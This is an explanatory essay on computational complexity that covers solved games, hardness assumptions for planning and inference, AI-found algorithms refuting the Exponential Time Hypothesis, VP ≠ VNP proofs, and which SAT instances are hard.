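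Most of these proofs allow positions that might never arise in play. Bläser and Czerner made sure that players can reach their positions through legal moves, but they quote Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's remark that players "would have a hard time trying to reach our board positions". The result may be easy to determine from a natural starting position even if it is hard to determine from arbitrary ones. In Hex, two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board, and John Nash proved that the first player can always win from an empty board. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could place a piece anywhere and then win by following that strategy, because an extra piece is never a disadvantage. The proof does not show which moves win, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them on large boards.

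### A single board size

EXPTIME-completeness describes how the work grows with board size n, but in standard chess n is always 8. Standard chess has finitely many positions, so a table of the best move for each would allow perfect play with one look-up per turn. In complexity-theoretic terms, it therefore takes constant time. The theorem about n-by-n boards would still hold if 8-by-8 chess turned out to be easy. Even if the general game had a polynomial-time algorithm, that algorithm could be far too slow on an 8-by-8 board.

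The practical obstacle to perfect chess is the number of positions, which Schaeffer and colleagues estimate at between 10^40 and 10^50. There are far fewer positions than lines of play, because many lines lead to the same position. A machine that evaluated 10^18 positions a second would still need about 300 trillion years to evaluate 10^40 of them.

### Solved games

Researchers distinguish three levels of solving a game. A game is ultra-weakly solved if the result of perfect play from the start is known, as in Hex. It is weakly solved if a practical strategy for achieving this result from the start is also known. It is strongly solved if the result is known for every position that can arise.

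Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers in 2007, showing that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. The project began in 1989, used more than 200 processors at its peak in 1992, and paused between 1996 and 2001 to wait for better computers. One part of the computation worked backwards from the end of the game, evaluating all positions with one piece, then two, and so on up to ten, to build a database of 39 trillion positions. The other part searched forwards from the start until it reached positions in the database. It examined about 10^14 positions, or one in five million of all those in the game.

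Othello has about 10^28 positions. Takizawa proved in *Othello is Solved* (2023) that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. He started from the 2,958,551 positions that have 50 empty squares, counting mirror images and rotations once. An existing program, Edax, estimated the value of each, and he selected 2,587 whose estimated values, if correct, would together prove the draw. Proving those values required solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and Edax searched 1.5 × 10^18 positions in all. At the speed Takizawa reports, this search would take a single 3-gigahertz processor core about 1,300 years.

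A program with only a weak solution is not a perfect optimizer. Takizawa's program never loses from the starting position, but if its opponent blunders, it may only draw when it could have won. He proposed the term "semi-strong" for a solution that always exploits such mistakes, and *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) describes one for Othello on a 6-by-6 board.

More recent results concern smaller games. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) extended the known weak solution of Connect Four to every position. Boards six columns wide have 69 billion positions with six rows, 1.5 trillion with seven, and 32 trillion with eight. The largest computation took under 18 hours. *The square achievement game on n × n boards* (October 2026) gave a computer-checked proof that the first player wins a game about completing squares on a 5-by-5 board.

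In the same month, *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) reported the first solutions of 23 small Go boards, with up to 30 intersections, under the ban on repeated positions. The ban makes it unsafe to reuse a stored result when the same position arises by another route, because different moves may be legal. Kharma and Schintke proved a condition under which reuse is safe. Using it cut the search about 6,000-fold, and their program solved the 5-by-5 board in 16 minutes. On the 4-by-7 board, Black wins by 28 points under a simpler ko rule but by only 12 under the ban, so perfect play under one set of rules can be a mistake under the other.

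Their proofs grew about tenfold for every two or three points added to the board, so even the 6-by-6 board was out of reach. If that rate continued, a proof for the standard 19-by-19 board would be at least 10^110 times as large as one for 30 points. Chess is also far from solved. If it required the same fraction of positions as Othello did, a proof would have to examine at least 10^30 of them, which would take about 50,000 years at 10^18 positions a second. Takizawa thinks chess might be the next major game to be weakly solved, but that this may take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

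### Beating people and playing perfectly

A program can beat every human long before anyone can make it play perfectly. Chinook, a checkers program by Schaeffer's group, was much stronger than all human players by 1996, 11 years before the game was solved.

Matches against people do not show how close a program is to perfect play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player, beat the program KataGo two games to one. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that he received a two-stone handicap in each game and that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. He was 18.5 points ahead at the start of the last game and won it by 11.5, so KataGo made up seven points. The result measures the gap in strength between Shin and KataGo. A perfect player might have lost too, since no strategy can overcome a large enough handicap against a good enough opponent.

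Because Othello has been solved, we can compare the Edax program's estimates with proven results. Takizawa gave Edax ten seconds on one processor core for each position with 50 empty squares, or about 340 days of computing in total, and more time for positions that looked close to a draw. All 2,587 of the predictions on which his proof depended were correct, but proving them took 1,300 years of processor time. He had selected these positions for the proof, so they are not a random sample, and Edax's quicker estimates for later positions were sometimes wrong.

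## Which hardness results rest on unproved assumptions

Some results about planning, inference and games prove outright that no efficient algorithm exists. Others prove it only under a further assumption, and one of those assumptions turned out to be false in October 2026.

| Result | Assumption needed to rule out an efficient algorithm | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning from incomplete observations without a deadline is undecidable | None | Proved |
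| Planning in a compact MDP with no limit on the horizon is EXPTIME-complete | None | Proved |
| Deciding who wins n-by-n chess or checkers with no limit on moves is EXPTIME-complete | None | Proved |
| Planning for two agents with separate observations is NEXP-complete | None | Proved |
| Always choosing the right move in n-by-n chess or checkers is hard | PSPACE ≠ EXPTIME | Open |
| POMDP planning with a polynomial horizon, STRIPS planning, and n-by-n Othello and Hex are PSPACE-complete | P ≠ PSPACE | Open |
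| Planning without observations is NP-complete, and exact Bayesian inference is #P-hard | P ≠ NP | Open |
| Randomized algorithms cannot estimate every conditional probability to within a fixed error below 1/2 | Randomized algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP efficiently | Open |
| No method samples efficiently from every diffusion model's posterior | One-way functions exist | Open |
| The time for inference must grow steeply with treewidth | ETH | False |
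| Near-optimal planning with informative sensors needs roughly quasi-polynomial time | ETH | False |

The open assumptions differ in strength. If one-way functions exist, then randomized algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP efficiently, which implies P ≠ NP. Since NP lies inside PSPACE, P ≠ NP implies P ≠ PSPACE. None of these implications is known to hold in reverse, so the PSPACE results, which assume the least, are the safest. A proof that P = NP would not settle whether planning for POMDPs is intractable.

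However the open questions turn out, at least one of two tasks is beyond every efficient program: POMDP planning with a polynomial horizon, or always playing n-by-n chess correctly. P differs from EXPTIME, so either P ≠ PSPACE or PSPACE ≠ EXPTIME. The first inequality would make the planning task intractable, and the second would do the same for chess. This conclusion is inferred from theorems about two separate subjects and is not itself a published theorem.

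### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP excludes only polynomial-time algorithms. It would allow an algorithm that solves 3-SAT formulas with n variables in 2^√n steps, which is 1,024 steps for 100 variables. To get sharper bounds, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It states that for some constant ε above zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in time proportional to 2^(εn).

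The hypothesis allowed for methods faster than exhaustive search. John Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, gives the example of a 1985 algorithm by Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer that takes about 1.618^n steps, multiplied by the length of the formula. Ignoring the length factor, 100 variables take 8 × 10^20 steps. At 10^18 steps a second, that is 13 minutes, compared with 40,000 years for exhaustive search. Since 1.618^n is about 2^(0.69n), the algorithm reduces the exponent from n to 0.69n. If ETH were true, no algorithm could reduce the exponent below some fixed positive fraction of n.

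In October 2026, AI models at two companies independently found algorithms that get below every percentage. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found its algorithm on 16 October using 14 million output tokens (fragments of words) and no human input, and researchers then worked with the model on the presentation. OpenAI announced its algorithm on 26 October, and Anthropic published the next day. Both algorithms are deterministic and count the satisfying assignments. Computers have checked both proofs in the proof language Lean. Szeider examined OpenAI's Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH.

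For formulas with n variables, both algorithms take at most 2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n)) steps, where C is a constant. As n grows, √(log n) grows faster than log log n, so the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n.

### How the algorithms avoid trying every assignment

Counting a formula's solutions is much easier when the formula splits into parts that share no variables. If 100 variables form two groups of 50 and no clause contains variables from both, a program can count the solutions for each group and multiply the results. It tries 2 × 2^50 assignments instead of 2^100. Hard formulas don't split this way because their clauses connect all the variables.

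OpenAI's main algorithm changes the formula until it splits into parts that share no variables, then works back to the original. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) illustrates this with a formula equivalent to "(a or b) and (b or c)", which has five solutions. This formula does not split as it stands because both clauses contain b.

True counts as 1 and false as 0, and each clause scores 1 if an assignment satisfies it and 0 if not. Multiplying the clause scores for each of the eight assignments and adding the products gives 5. If we replace b with the mixture (1 - T) × b + T × c in the second clause only, the total becomes 5 - 2T.

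At T = 0 the formula is the original one. At T = 1 the second clause becomes "c or c", so it no longer mentions b. The formula then splits into "a or b", which has three solutions, and "c", which has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total is linear in T with slope -2, so at T = 0 it is 5, the number of solutions to the original formula.

In a large formula the total is a curve rather than a line, and the algorithm reconstructs it from its height, slope and higher rates of change at several values of T. No single value of T can cut every link in a hard formula, so clauses may still depend on summaries of other groups, such as the number of true variables in a group. The algorithm has to try every combination of summary values. Smaller groups take less work to count but need more summaries, and using fewer values of T requires more rates of change. The saving is small because reducing one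 part of the work increases another.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's best bounds both come from a related problem about networks of tables. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) defines OpenAI's version, in which each connection in the network carries a bit and each node has a table that assigns a number to the bits on its connections. The task is to multiply these numbers together for each possible setting of the bits, then add up the products. In Anthropic's version, each pair of the K nodes shares a string of bits. Anthropic's algorithm rewrites the requirement that two nodes agree on their shared string as a sum of terms with plus and minus signs, each of which can be computed with little work in its own order (Majdoddin, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, 2026). It then merges groups of nodes and repeats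 this on the smaller network.

This repetition produces the square root in the running time. Each extra round squares the number of nodes the algorithm can handle, so log K doubles, and multiplies the exponent by about 1/√2. Two rounds quadruple log K and halve the exponent, so the exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log K).

### How large an input must be

For a formula with m clauses, Anthropic's bound has an exponent of order m/√(log m). At m = 2^100, or about 10^30 clauses, √(log m) is 10, so the exponent is ten times smaller than m, ignoring constants. It is twenty times smaller than m only when m reaches 2^400.

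The constants matter more than the square root at any formula size that could occur. When the number of clauses per variable is bounded, OpenAI's exponent is C × n/√(ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. This is below n only if ln n exceeds C^2. With C = 10, that requires more than 10^43 variables. Dias and Lima traced the constants through the proof for random formulas with 4.26 clauses per variable and found that C is about 600,000. The proof then guarantees an advantage over exhaustive search only if the number of variables, written in binary, has more than 500 billion digits.

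OpenAI's algorithm uses exhaustive search on inputs below Szeider's figure of 2^131071 variables and clauses. That figure comes from the parameter 2^17 = 131,072. The algorithm divides the logarithm of the input size by this parameter and rounds down, and if the result is zero, it adds up every case directly. The version with the curve, in the main text of OpenAI's paper, uses exhaustive search below about 2^(10^10) variables.

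Anthropic's algorithm has lower crossover points, the sizes at which its proved running time falls below that of the best earlier algorithms. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin lowered the crossover from about 2^33858 clauses to 2^420 by choosing parameters more carefully and counting steps more exactly. For general 3-SAT formulas, he estimates that the crossover falls from 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables to 2^(8.6 × 10^9). These figures include only the largest term of the running time, so the real crossovers may be higher. Even 2^420, about 10^126, is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10^80.

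He also argues that better constants cannot close this gap. For a class of methods that includes Anthropic's algorithm, he proves that the exponent cannot shrink faster than 1/log K, so none of them can gain anything on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. A usable algorithm would need an exponent that shrinks like a power of K. Dias and Lima found that one form of OpenAI's method with the curve needs at least 2^(c√n) steps, for some constant c, on random formulas with more than three clauses per variable, so it cannot run in polynomial time. Their result does not cover OpenAI's algorithm for networks of tables.

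The refutation of ETH therefore doesn't help an agent plan its next action. The hypothesis described how running time grows as inputs become arbitrarily large, and it failed at sizes that no physical agent will reach.

### What the refutation did to planning and inference

Two of the earlier results have no proof without the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi used ETH to show that their quasi-polynomial planner for agents with informative sensors is close to the fastest possible. Without ETH, the planner still works, but a much faster one is not ruled out. P ≠ NP cannot simply replace ETH in this argument, because if the planning problem were NP-hard, their planner would solve every problem in NP in quasi-polynomial time, which few theorists think possible.

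Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag used ETH to show that inference needs low treewidth. Their conclusion may still be true even if ETH is false, but the new algorithms also apply to inference. Fair coins can represent the probabilities in a table (three coins for 3/8, for example), so exact inference with two-valued variables, few parents and short table entries becomes a counting problem of about the same size as the network. Such inference therefore takes 2^o(n) time for n variables, where the exponent is a vanishing fraction of n. This bound is a deduction from the counting theorems, and the networks would have to be just as impractically large before the new algorithms became faster.

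An older conjecture can replace ETH in many proofs. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which states that for every constant ε above zero, no algorithm solves SAT on inputs of length L in time 2^(L^(1-ε)). Refuting it would require an algorithm that reduces the exponent to something like L^0.99, a much larger saving than a logarithmic factor. At L = 2^1000, dividing the exponent by √(log L) makes it about 32 times smaller, while reducing it to L^0.99 makes it 1,024 times smaller. The new algorithms are therefore consistent with the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Like ETH, the hypothesis is unproved and would imply P ≠ NP.

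*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) disputes a WIRED headline that declared decades of computer science research "irrelevant". It shows that the Satisfiability Hypothesis is equivalent to a similar statement about 3-SAT in terms of the number of variables. It also shows that if a polynomial-time reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size s (its variables plus its clauses) into an instance of size about s^b, the hypothesis rules out algorithms that take 2^(L^(1/b - ε)) steps on instances of size L, for any ε > 0. For example, if a reduction to colouring a map of n countries with three colours squared the size of the formula, the hypothesis would rule out an algorithm that takes 2^(n^0.49) steps, because 0.49 is below 1/2. For general graphs, a known reduction increases the size by only a constant factor, so the hypothesis rules out even 2^(n^0.99) steps.

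The same rule applies when a parameter such as treewidth measures difficulty. Brunner and colleagues list several graph problems but not Bayesian networks, so the bound below is inferred from their theorem. Cooper's network for a 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses has n + 2m - 1 nodes, and its treewidth w is smaller than that. If inference took only 2^(w^0.99) steps, times a polynomial in the size of the network, 3-SAT would take about 2^((n + 2m)^0.99) steps, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis would be false. The junction-tree algorithm needs about 2^w steps, and under the hypothesis no algorithm can reduce that exponent to w^c for any fixed c < 1.

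This restores only part of what Kwisthout and colleagues proved. Their bound also covered algorithms that spend any computable amount of time on the graph alone, which matters for networks with few variables that each take very many values. The Satisfiability Hypothesis also cannot be used to distinguish an exponent of w from one of w / log w.

A similar argument may preserve the bound for planning with informative sensors. Lower bounds of this kind often start by translating a formula of size s into an instance of size N = 2^√s. The transfer rule allows the time this translation takes. A planner that took N^((log N)^0.9) steps would then solve the formula in 2^(s^0.95) steps, contrary to the Satisfiability Hypothesis. If the proof by Golowich and colleagues has this form, the hypothesis implies their bound with a slightly smaller exponent, but that too is an inference.

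Another assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], gives sharper bounds for treewidth. Finding k mutual friends among n users by trying every group takes about n^k steps. Under the assumption, no algorithm can do it in time F(k) × n^c, where c is a fixed constant and F is any computable function. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) derives from earlier work that, under the same assumption, no algorithm can colour a graph of treewidth t with three colours in 2^o(t) steps times a polynomial in the size of the graph, provided that one can compute how large t must be for any given saving in the exponent.

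A Bayesian network can represent the colouring problem with one node for each country and one for each border. Adding "and" nodes in the arrangement Kwisthout and colleagues used increases the treewidth by at most three, so the same bound also applies to inference, though Molter does not mention this. Clique algorithms have improved too. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) cites a new method by Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir that refutes another long-standing conjecture about cliques, but the exponent in the method's running time is still proportional to k, so it does not refute Molter's assumption.

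### VP ≠ VNP

In November 2026 the same two companies proved a lower bound for arithmetic circuits that theorists had sought since the late 1970s. These circuits start from input numbers and constants and can only add and multiply. Leslie Valiant defined VP as, roughly, the polynomials that such circuits can compute with a moderate number of operations. VNP contains the polynomials obtained by summing a polynomial from VP over exponentially many 0/1 settings of some of its variables. Valiant conjectured that VP and VNP differ.

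The hardest polynomials in VNP include the permanent, which is defined like the determinant of a matrix but with all its minus signs changed to plus. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, compares them for the matrix with rows 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 and 7, 8, 9:

determinant = 1 × (45 - 48) - 2 × (36 - 42) + 3 × (32 - 35) = 0

permanent = 1 × (45 + 48) + 2 × (36 + 42) + 3 × (32 + 35) = 450

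The determinant and the permanent of an n-by-n matrix both have n! terms. The determinant's minus signs allow a polynomial-size circuit to compute it without going through the terms one by one, but nobody knows a comparable method for the permanent, which has no minus signs. If a 1 in row i and column j means worker i can do job j, and a 0 means they cannot, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job.

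On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, about four hours apart according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. Both proofs have versions checked in Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's proof shows circuits for the permanent need at least n^(c × (log n)^(1/3)) operations for some constant c. OpenAI's bound has 1/4 in place of 1/3. Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial, but their exponents grow very slowly. With c = 1, Anthropic's exponent reaches 10 only when log n is 1,000. The best known circuits need about 2^n operations.

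VP ≠ VNP does not settle P versus NP, because programs can do more than add and multiply. They can also read the individual bits of a number, compare numbers and branch on the result. VP ≠ VNP does not rule out a program that uses these operations to compute permanents quickly, and such a program would prove P = NP because computing the permanent is #P-hard. P = NP would make it easy to find solutions and to estimate their number, but it is not known to make exact counting easy, so Gil goes too far in adding that such a program must exist if P = NP.

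The theorem is relevant to one way of doing inference, in which some programs compile a Bayesian network into an arithmetic circuit and then answer each query with a single pass through it. The circuit has an input for each value of each variable, normally set to 1 if the evidence allows that value and 0 if not. Consider a network for n workers and n jobs, with a fair coin for each pair of worker i and job j, and nodes that check whether the coins give every worker exactly one job and every job exactly one worker. Suppose the evidence is that the check succeeds, and we set the input for "coin ij is true" to the number x_ij and the input for "coin ij is false" to 1. The circuit then multiplies the x_ij in each valid assignment, adds up these products, and divides the sum by 2^(n^2). That sum is the permanent of the matrix x.

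A compiled circuit of polynomial size would therefore contradict VP ≠ VNP. So some simple Bayesian networks have no small compiled circuit, and this conclusion needs no unproved assumption. It is an inference from the theorem, since Aaronson and Gil do not discuss Bayesian networks. In 1982, Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved that circuits for the permanent need exponential size if they never use negative numbers, and most compiled circuits never use them. The new theorem also covers circuits that do use negative numbers, but its bound is much weaker.

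The theorem does not show that inference itself is intractable. Ordinary evidence sets the inputs only to 0 or 1, so a smaller circuit might compute a different polynomial that still gives the right answers for those inputs. The theorem also does not apply to programs that are not arithmetic circuits.

### P versus NP in December 2026

P versus NP was still open on 3 December, when Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity that nobody should expect AI to settle it soon. He had given his reasons there in June, in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026). A proof of P ≠ NP must rule out every polynomial-time algorithm, including those that look nothing like a search, and the only general way to analyse such algorithms is to simulate them. Theorists have known since the 1970s that simulation and the self-reference used in the time hierarchy theorem cannot settle the question by themselves.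 Such arguments would work equally well if every program could consult the same outside source of answers, but some sources make P equal to NP and others make them differ. Nobody can even prove that SAT cannot be solved in about n^2 steps.

Later results have weakened part of Fortnow's case. In June he could not get an AI to produce a complete Lean proof of an elementary fact about P, and he advised against formal methods. By the end of November, AI models had produced Lean-checked proofs of two major results in complexity theory. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP also show that the old self-referential argument can still contribute to new lower bounds, since they compress the circuits and then end with a form of that argument. Varun Kanade of the University of Oxford, whom 张 quotes, nevertheless thinks that P versus NP needs new mathematical methods.

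Aaronson had put the probability of P ≠ NP at 97 percent. He lowered it to 95 percent when ETH was disproved and raised it to 96 percent after VP ≠ VNP was proved. On 25 November he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). He and Fortnow therefore agree that P ≠ NP is probably true but disagree about how soon anyone will prove it.

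A proof of P ≠ NP would establish the results in the table that assume P ≠ NP or P ≠ PSPACE, but not those about randomized algorithms and one-way functions, which need stronger assumptions. If P = NP, planning without observations would be tractable in the formal sense, but the algorithm, like one that refuted ETH, might be useless at realistic sizes.

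## Which instances are hard

SAT is NP-complete, yet SAT solvers routinely solve formulas with millions of variables. Chip designers use them to check that two versions of a circuit always give the same output, and programmers use them to look for bugs. Some planners use them too, by translating the question "is there a plan of at most 50 steps?" into a formula. Trying every assignment to a million variables would take 2^1,000,000 steps, so the solvers must avoid nearly all of the search on these formulas.

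For any single instance, some program has the answer built in and prints it immediately. An instance can therefore be hard or easy only for a particular algorithm. To say how hard a problem is for algorithms in general, we need a family of instances.

### Formulas from industry

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in 1996. The solver sets a variable, works out what follows and repeats. When it reaches a contradiction, it finds a combination of settings that caused it and adds a clause forbidding that combination. Suppose a formula contains "(not a or b)", "(not a or c)" and "(not b or not c)". Setting a to true forces b and c to be true, which violates the third clause, so the solver adds the clause "not a". A simple backtracking solver, which adds no such clauses, might set 20 unrelated variables first and then rediscover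 this contradiction under each of their 2^20 settings.

Clause learning works well only on some formulas, and researchers have proposed several explanations. In 2003 Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman suggested that industrial formulas have small backdoors, which are sets of variables that, once set correctly, let a solver settle all the others by simple reasoning. One logistics planning formula with 6,783 variables had a backdoor of only 12, which have 4,096 possible settings. But there are about 2 × 10^37 ways to choose 12 variables from 6,783, so a solver also needs good rules of thumb for finding the right ones.

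Another explanation is that the variables fall into communities, with most clauses linking variables within one community. Low treewidth, which makes Bayesian inference fast, also helps here. Neither communities nor backdoors fully explain the solvers' success. Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia proved in 2016 that random formulas with strong communities can still force such solvers to take exponentially many steps.

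The solvers' reputation also comes partly from selection, since engineers tend to drop formulations that their solver cannot finish. Some small formulas remain very hard for clause learning. One with only 380 variables encodes the obviously false claim that 20 pigeons can fit into 19 holes with no two sharing a hole. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the kind of reasoning these solvers use needs exponentially many steps to refute such formulas as the number of pigeons grows.

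### Random formulas

Random formulas lack the structure of industrial ones, and their difficulty depends mainly on the number of clauses per variable. To generate a random 3-SAT formula, one picks three different variables for each clause and negates each with probability 1/2. In 1992 David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque found that a standard search program needed the most computation at about 4.3 clauses per variable. Later estimates for large formulas put the peak near 4.27, which is also where random formulas change from almost always satisfiable to almost never.

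A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with 100 variables and m clauses has 2^100 × (7/8)^m solutions on average. With 300 clauses the average is about 5 × 10^12, and a search usually finds a solution quickly. With 800 clauses the average is about 5 × 10^-17, so there is almost certainly no solution, and most attempts reach a contradiction after a few choices. With 427 clauses the average is about 200,000, but many formulas have no solution and a few have a huge number. A solver may then have to set many variables before a wrong choice leads to a contradiction.

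The work falls off faster below the peak than above it. Survey propagation, a method that physicists developed in 2002, solves random formulas with a million variables at 4.2 clauses per variable, just below the peak. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that at any fixed ratio well above the peak, the reasoning that clause-learning solvers use takes exponentially many steps to refute almost every formula, though nobody has proved this for all algorithms.

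### Small random errors

Linear programming is the problem of finding the largest value of a weighted sum under linear limits, as when a factory manager decides how much of each product to make. The permitted combinations form a solid with flat faces. The simplex method moves from corner to corner, improving the sum at each step. In practice it usually needs only a few times as many steps as there are limits.

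In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed distorted cubes on which the method visits every corner. One of them asks for the largest value of 100x + 10y + z, where no variable is negative and

x ≤ 1

20x + y ≤ 100

200x + 20y + z ≤ 10,000

The best answer, z = 10,000 with x and y at zero, is one step from the starting corner, where all three variables are zero. The simplex method's usual rule is to raise the variable with the largest weight first, and following it takes seven steps. With 50 variables, it would take 2^50 - 1 steps, or about 10^15. Other algorithms solve every linear program in polynomial time, so the problem itself is tractable even though these cubes are hard for the simplex method with this rule.

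Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng gave an explanation for the method's success in 2004. In their smoothed analysis, an opponent chooses the instance x, and then a small random error changes every number in it. The smoothed running time is

max over x of E[T(x + σg)]

where T is the number of steps, g is a list of independent errors drawn from a bell curve, σ sets their size, and E is the average over the errors. They proved that for one version of the simplex method this is polynomial in the size of the program and in 1/σ. Most programs close to a Klee-Minty cube are therefore easy, and an opponent who cannot control the last few digits of each number cannot keep the method slow.

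Prices and measurements contain errors of this kind, but a logical formula does not, since changing one literal may change its meaning completely. René Beier and Berthold Vöcking showed in 2004 that random errors in the numbers make a problem of yes-or-no choices easy if and only if a randomized algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in the numbers themselves, rather than in the number of digits. Choosing which items to pack into a knapsack meets this condition, but finding the shortest route through a list of cities does not, unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently.

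### What counts as typical

Industrial formulas and random formulas with the same number of variables can differ enormously in difficulty, so a claim about typical instances means little unless it specifies a probability distribution. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that an agent's competence is defined only relative to a distribution of tasks, and that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy it. The second claim depends on how one measures change. If two distributions differ by at most 0.01 in the probability they give to any set of tasks, the agent's chance of failure differs by at most 0.01. But if a small change means altering each task slightly, every task might become one on which the agent fails.

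Mean running time is also a poor test of whether an algorithm is "fast on average", because the result can depend on the machine. Suppose an algorithm takes n^2 steps on every input of n bits except one, on which it takes 2^n. Its mean over all inputs is only about n^2 + 1. On a machine that needs the square of that number of steps, the mean is about n^4 + 2^n, though the algorithm is still slow on only one input. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) therefore uses a definition equivalent to one by Leonid Levin. An algorithm is polynomial on average if the probability that it takes more than T steps is at most some polynomial in n divided by T^c, for a constant c above zero, so slow inputs are acceptable if they become rarer as the running time grows.

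The average case is as bad as the worst case under the universal distribution, which gives a string x a probability proportional to 2^-K(x). Here K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have a very short program, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than a million bits. Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, proved that every algorithm's average running time under this distribution is of the same order as its worst case. So unless P = NP, no algorithm for an NP-complete problem runs in polynomial time on average under this distribution.

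Quicksort, for example, compares every item in a list with one chosen item, splits the list into smaller and larger items, and repeats this on both parts. If it always chooses the first item, a randomly shuffled list of 1,000 items takes about 11,000 comparisons on average. An already sorted list takes 499,500, because one of the two parts is always empty. Sorted lists have short descriptions, so they are far more probable under the universal distribution than under random shuffling.

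The general proof works for any algorithm A that always halts. For each length n, let w be the first input of that length on which A takes longest. A program that is given n can find w by running A on every input of length n. This program is c bits long, where c doesn't depend on n, so among inputs of length n the universal distribution gives w a probability of at least about 2^-c. The average running time is therefore at least about 2^-c times the worst-case time.

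That factor can be extremely small. If c is 10,000 bits and A takes 2^n steps in the worst case, the bound exceeds one step only for inputs longer than 10,000 bits. Li and Vitanyi note that the bound is most useful when the slow inputs have a very short description, as sorted lists do.

An agent that does not know where its problems come from might adopt the universal distribution as its prior. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a reason: if the true prior is computable, using the universal one is provably as good. Such an agent cannot expect hard instances to be negligibly rare. By its own prior, they are common enough to keep its average running time within a constant factor of the worst case. (No agent can use this prior exactly, since no program can compute K.)

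However, a prior expresses what the agent expects, and the instances the agent meets may be much easier. An algorithm that is fast on average under the universal distribution is also fast on average under every computable one. But an algorithm can be slow on average under the universal distribution and still fast under a computable one, as quicksort is on shuffled lists. The slow input w is also unlikely to turn up by chance, because the obvious way to produce it is to run A on all 2^n inputs. Bogdanov and Trevisan mention the argument that every distribution found in nature should be samplable, meaning that an efficient program could generate instances from it.

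*Time-Bounded Universal Distributions* (Antunes and Fortnow, 2005) made the connection between samplable distributions and hard instances precise. It compares K(x) with the length of the shortest program that outputs x within a polynomial time limit. The difference is the computational depth of x. Random strings have almost no depth because they have no short program, fast or slow. A string of a million zeros has almost none because its short program is fast. A deep string has a short program that takes a very long time to run, and w may be such a string.

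Under a hardness assumption, a problem is easy on average for every samplable distribution exactly when some algorithm solves each n-bit instance x in 2^(O(d + log n)) steps, where d is the depth of x. Only deep instances of such a problem can be slow to solve, and no fast process is likely to produce them. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity (2022)* describes a later version of this result that uses a probabilistic measure of depth and needs no assumption.

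### Instances that people make hard

Cryptographers need an efficient way to generate instances that are almost always hard. A one-way function, which is easy to compute but almost always hard to invert, would provide one. Multiplying two large random primes is a standard candidate. Bogdanov and Trevisan point out that cryptographic tasks such as digital signatures are impossible unless one-way functions exist.

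NP-hardness alone does not make a code secure. It guarantees only that some instances are hard, but the instances a code generates must be hard, and the rightful user must know their solutions. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman based a code on an NP-complete problem, finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. So that the recipient could decode messages, they used disguised versions of easy lists, in which each number was larger than the sum of all the earlier ones. Adi Shamir found a polynomial-time attack on these lists in 1982, although the general problem is still NP-complete. *What AI Cannot Solve* (Zhang, 2026) makes the same point about undecidable problems. No algorithm can solve every instance of such a problem, but the particular instances a code uses may still be easy.

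Many codes rely on problems that are probably not NP-hard, such as factoring. Given a number's prime factors, anyone can quickly check a "yes" or "no" answer to a question such as "does it have a prime factor below 1,000?" Few theorists think any NP-complete problem has this property. A fast factoring algorithm would therefore break many codes, probably without proving P = NP.

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds consistent with what theorists knew. He imagined a teacher who wants to embarrass the young Carl Friedrich Gauss with a problem that Gauss cannot solve but whose answer the teacher can show the class.

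| World | What is true there | Can the teacher succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | No, Gauss can solve any problem whose answer the class can check |
| Heuristica | NP has hard instances, but they are rare under every samplable distribution | Only by spending about as long finding the problem as Gauss spends solving it |
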